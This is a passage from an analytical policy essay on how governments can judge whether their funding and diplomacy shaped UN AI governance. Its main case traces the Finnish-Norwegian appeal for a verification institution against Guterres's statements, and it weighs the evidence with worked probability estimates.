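Suppose Ireland starts funding an AI body and Denmark doesn't. In the two years before, the body took up 2 of Ireland's 10 requests and 3 of Denmark's 10. In the two years after, it takes up 5 of each. Ireland gained three and Denmark gained two, so the payment explains about one extra request, and that difference could easily be chance.

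The comparison is fair only if the two countries would otherwise have fared alike, and good matches are scarce in a network with ten members. The comparison is more convincing when a state gets its post for reasons unrelated to the subject being negotiated. EU governments fix the order of the Council presidency years ahead, so no government can time its turn to coincide with a law on which it was about to get its way anyway. Thomson's finding that laws end up closer to the chair's position is therefore harder to attribute to timing.

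Payments are different because governments choose which bodies to fund, and they tend to choose ones that already agree with them. Spain is one of three governments that fund the UN's scientific panel. But in *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Guterres thanked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica for leading the talks that created the panel. Spain therefore had a say in the design before the panel had any members to fund. Someone who compared funders with other states might find that the funders liked the design more and conclude that their money had bought it, even though the design came before the funding.

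Checking dates exposes many mistaken claims of influence. Anything a body planned before talks about a gift began cannot be a result of the gift. A new body may have no earlier plans on record, so a donor should ask for its draft work programme before making an offer.

### Borrowed credit and counted speeches

A small state can also take credit for something a large one wanted. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to discuss AI, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, has called for more international cooperation on testing new models. If the G20 endorses joint testing, Norway will be able to credit its November agreement with Britain on AI, and a researcher who reads only Norwegian documents might believe that claim. But Burnham and Bailey have their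 own reasons, and Britain would probably have raised the subject without the agreement.

Ministries count speeches and signatures because they are easy to count. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's main week in 2026, up from three in 2017, Global Issues reported. This measures how worried leaders are, or how worried they want to appear. The number of signatures depends on whether leaders or states are counted. Ranne's party counted nearly 40 leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in mid-November, while Gill counted 32 states and the European Commission. Finland accounted for two of the leaders, its president and its prime minister.

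Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, argue that people should judge the UN Dialogue by its follow-through and not by participation alone. They would also check whether the knowledge of the groups consulted had shaped the conclusions. A government can do the same with its own submission by looking for a sentence in the final summary that would be different without it.

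### Tracing one demand: an institution that can verify

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds. On 23 November Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The two countries might claim that their proposal led to his request, so judging their influence should include tracing where the ideas came from.

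- **May 2023.** Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect and audit AI projects above a capability threshold.
- **June 2023.** Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, have also used the nuclear agency as a model.
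- **September 2024.** The UN's advisory body on AI recommended smaller steps, including an exchange for standards and a small AI office, and Guterres gave these his full support, according to the UN. The advisers thought an institution with powers of verification might become necessary if the risks grew.
- **September 2025.** Scientists and former heads of state asked governments, in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.
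- **February 2026.** Guterres argued that without a "common baseline" regions would end up with incompatible rules, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026).
- **July 2026.** He asked for international safety standards and common approaches to testing and risk management, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported.
- **16 September 2026.** He said countries needed to identify when more powerful systems may require stronger safeguards, and warned that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

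All three functions in the Nordic appeal therefore had precedents, and Guterres had supported versions of most of them. The table compares the appeal with what he said before and after it.

| Finland and Norway, 21 September | Guterres before the appeal | Guterres in November |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | International safety standards | Shared safety measures and clear standards |
| Independent evaluation and verification | Common testing; criticism of "unverifiable" pauses | Independent evaluation; common ways to "evaluate and verify risks" |
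| States convene when models cross thresholds | Identify when systems need stronger safeguards | Not among the contents he listed |
| A new institution | An agency inspired by the IAEA (2023) | "Independent and credible oversight", with no institution named |

The November column combines three reports of the UN chief's statements: his list in Barbados, from allAfrica (2026); his exact request, from Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*; and his speech to the Security Council a day later, from Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

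The best evidence that the sponsors gained influence is Guterres's launch-day post, quoted in Asianet Newsable (2026), which repeated their request for an institution. But he would probably have welcomed a similar initiative from anybody, so the post is weaker evidence than it seems.

Guterres's speech to the General Assembly the next day is more revealing, because his staff had probably written most of it before the appeal. *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that he called for a "multilateral AI risk management framework" with credible and independent oversight. He used almost the same words in Barbados two months later. The phrase may even come from the US, where NIST published an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Finland and Norway had to show their text to other governments before the launch, so Guterres's office may have seen it early,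 but there is no public record of that.

The deadline was new in November. In September Guterres had asked leaders only to "work towards" a framework. Gill said that the Barbados summit would build on the momentum from the Nordic appeal and the Paris Call. This counts in the sponsors' favour because he was in a position to know, but he was not neutral. He helped to organise the summit, and the UN had encouraged states to sign the appeal, according to Ranne. Guterres also had other reasons to hurry. In Barbados he cited recent outages, cyberattacks and developers' own warnings, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). His term also ends on 31 December.

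Those warnings may explain both texts. Anews reported that Norway's prime minister, Støre, told the Norwegian outlet VG that the appeal was a response to concerns from people at AI companies. Guterres had cited the same concerns on 16 September. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay that month proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, capability thresholds and a path to shared standards. If Amodei and others like him influenced both Guterres and the Nordic governments, the two texts would be similar even if neither side had read the other's.

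The content also moved away from what the sponsors wanted. Støre had compared the institution to the IAEA, which sends inspectors. Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems.

Some invented probabilities show how much each piece of evidence should count. Suppose an observer starts with a 25 percent chance that the appeal shaped the November request, or odds of 1 to 3. If it did, there might still be a 50 percent chance that Guterres would leave out the institution, perhaps to avoid a fight with Washington. If it didn't, the chance that he would leave it out is 90 percent. Since he did leave it out, the odds fall to 1/3 × 0.5/0.9, or about 0.19, a probability of 16 percent.

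Suppose someone finds an internal UN draft whose wording changed right after a meeting with Norwegian diplomats. If such a document would turn up in 30 percent of cases where the appeal mattered and 1 percent of cases where it didn't, finding it raises the probability that the appeal mattered to 85 percent. Searching and finding nothing lowers that probability only to 12 percent. The figures are guesses, but a single dated document would clearly be much stronger evidence than another minister's statement.

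Short of such a document, a few developments would strengthen the sponsors' case.

- A General Assembly resolution asks for an institution that convenes states when models cross capability thresholds. Many people have asked for common standards, but this combination is unusual enough to trace.
- A government that had kept its distance explains that Finland or Norway persuaded it. France did not sign at the launch, but by mid-November its prime minister had, according to Ranne's party. France also had its own plans for AI, so the signature alone says little about persuasion.
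- The framework advances faster than similar projects without Nordic sponsors. In July Guterres announced a fund for AI capacity-building and a network of centres for the same purpose. The network grew from more than 20 centres to 27 by November. The fund has a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges and no named donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. If governments are negotiating the framework by the end of 2027 and the fund is still empty, Nordic support is one plausible reason.

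On the present evidence, Finland and Norway probably added some pressure for a deadline but had little effect on what Guterres asked for. Any influence they had was only on a request, since, as Guterres said in 2023, member states would have to create the institution themselves.

### Checks at six months, two years and five years

A government should set its review dates before it commits money, staff or diplomatic effort, and it should have people who did not run the campaign, such as staff in its audit office, judge the results. The checks below apply to all three kinds of resource.

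| When | Signs of success | Signs of failure | What to do after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | A dated draft has a change that the state asked for and few others did. A named official is working on it. | Thanks, photographs and a line in the summary. Nobody can point to a changed sentence. | Change the request or the people making it, but don't pay more. |
| Two years | Members have adopted the text and put their own money or staff into it. A former opponent confirms the state's part. | Members are still "exploring". The state is the only funder, or similar states got the same without paying. | Stop paying for influence when the current agreement ends. |
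| Five years | Companies or governments behave differently, for instance by admitting evaluators before a model's release. This continues without the state's grant. | Nobody uses the rule, or the largest members have taken the subject elsewhere. | Leave, or stay only for benefits that don't depend on influence. |

For the UN Dialogue, Bąk and colleagues offer more specific early signs: a short list of workstreams, named people from different regions to run them, a reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the July session produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives. If nobody is running it by January 2027, six months after the session, that would suggest the states that promoted it have not yet gained influence through it.

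The Nordic appeal will be six months old on 21 March 2027, when a new Secretary-General will have been in office for less than three months. Guterres plans to recommend that his successor pay special attention to controlling AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. If the successor drops the framework, Finland and Norway will need a group of member states to continue it. Even if the successor keeps it, they can't count that as their success without evidence of their role.

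Whether a state should stop paying for influence depends on how much its payments change the outcome, not on whether it is getting what it wants. Suppose a rule on reporting AI incidents would be worth $10 million to a government, which thinks the rule has a 60 percent chance of passing with its support and a 55 percent chance without it. The support is worth 5 percent of $10 million, or $500,000. Continuing it for three years at $200,000 a year would cost $600,000, so the government should stop, even if the rule is likely to pass.

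Some payments should continue anyway. A state must pay compulsory dues to keep its vote, and a grant that trains regulators in poor countries may be good aid even if it changes no text. If a government does stop paying, a year's notice gives the body time to find another donor. The notice also tests the state's leverage, because members that value its contribution have a year to offer something in return.

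Five years can be too short to judge whether a large demand has succeeded. The small island states waited 31 years for a fund for loss and damage, so a review after five would have found nothing. But their campaign mostly took diplomats' time rather than money. A government with a slow cause can likewise have its diplomats keep making the request after funding for the cause ends.
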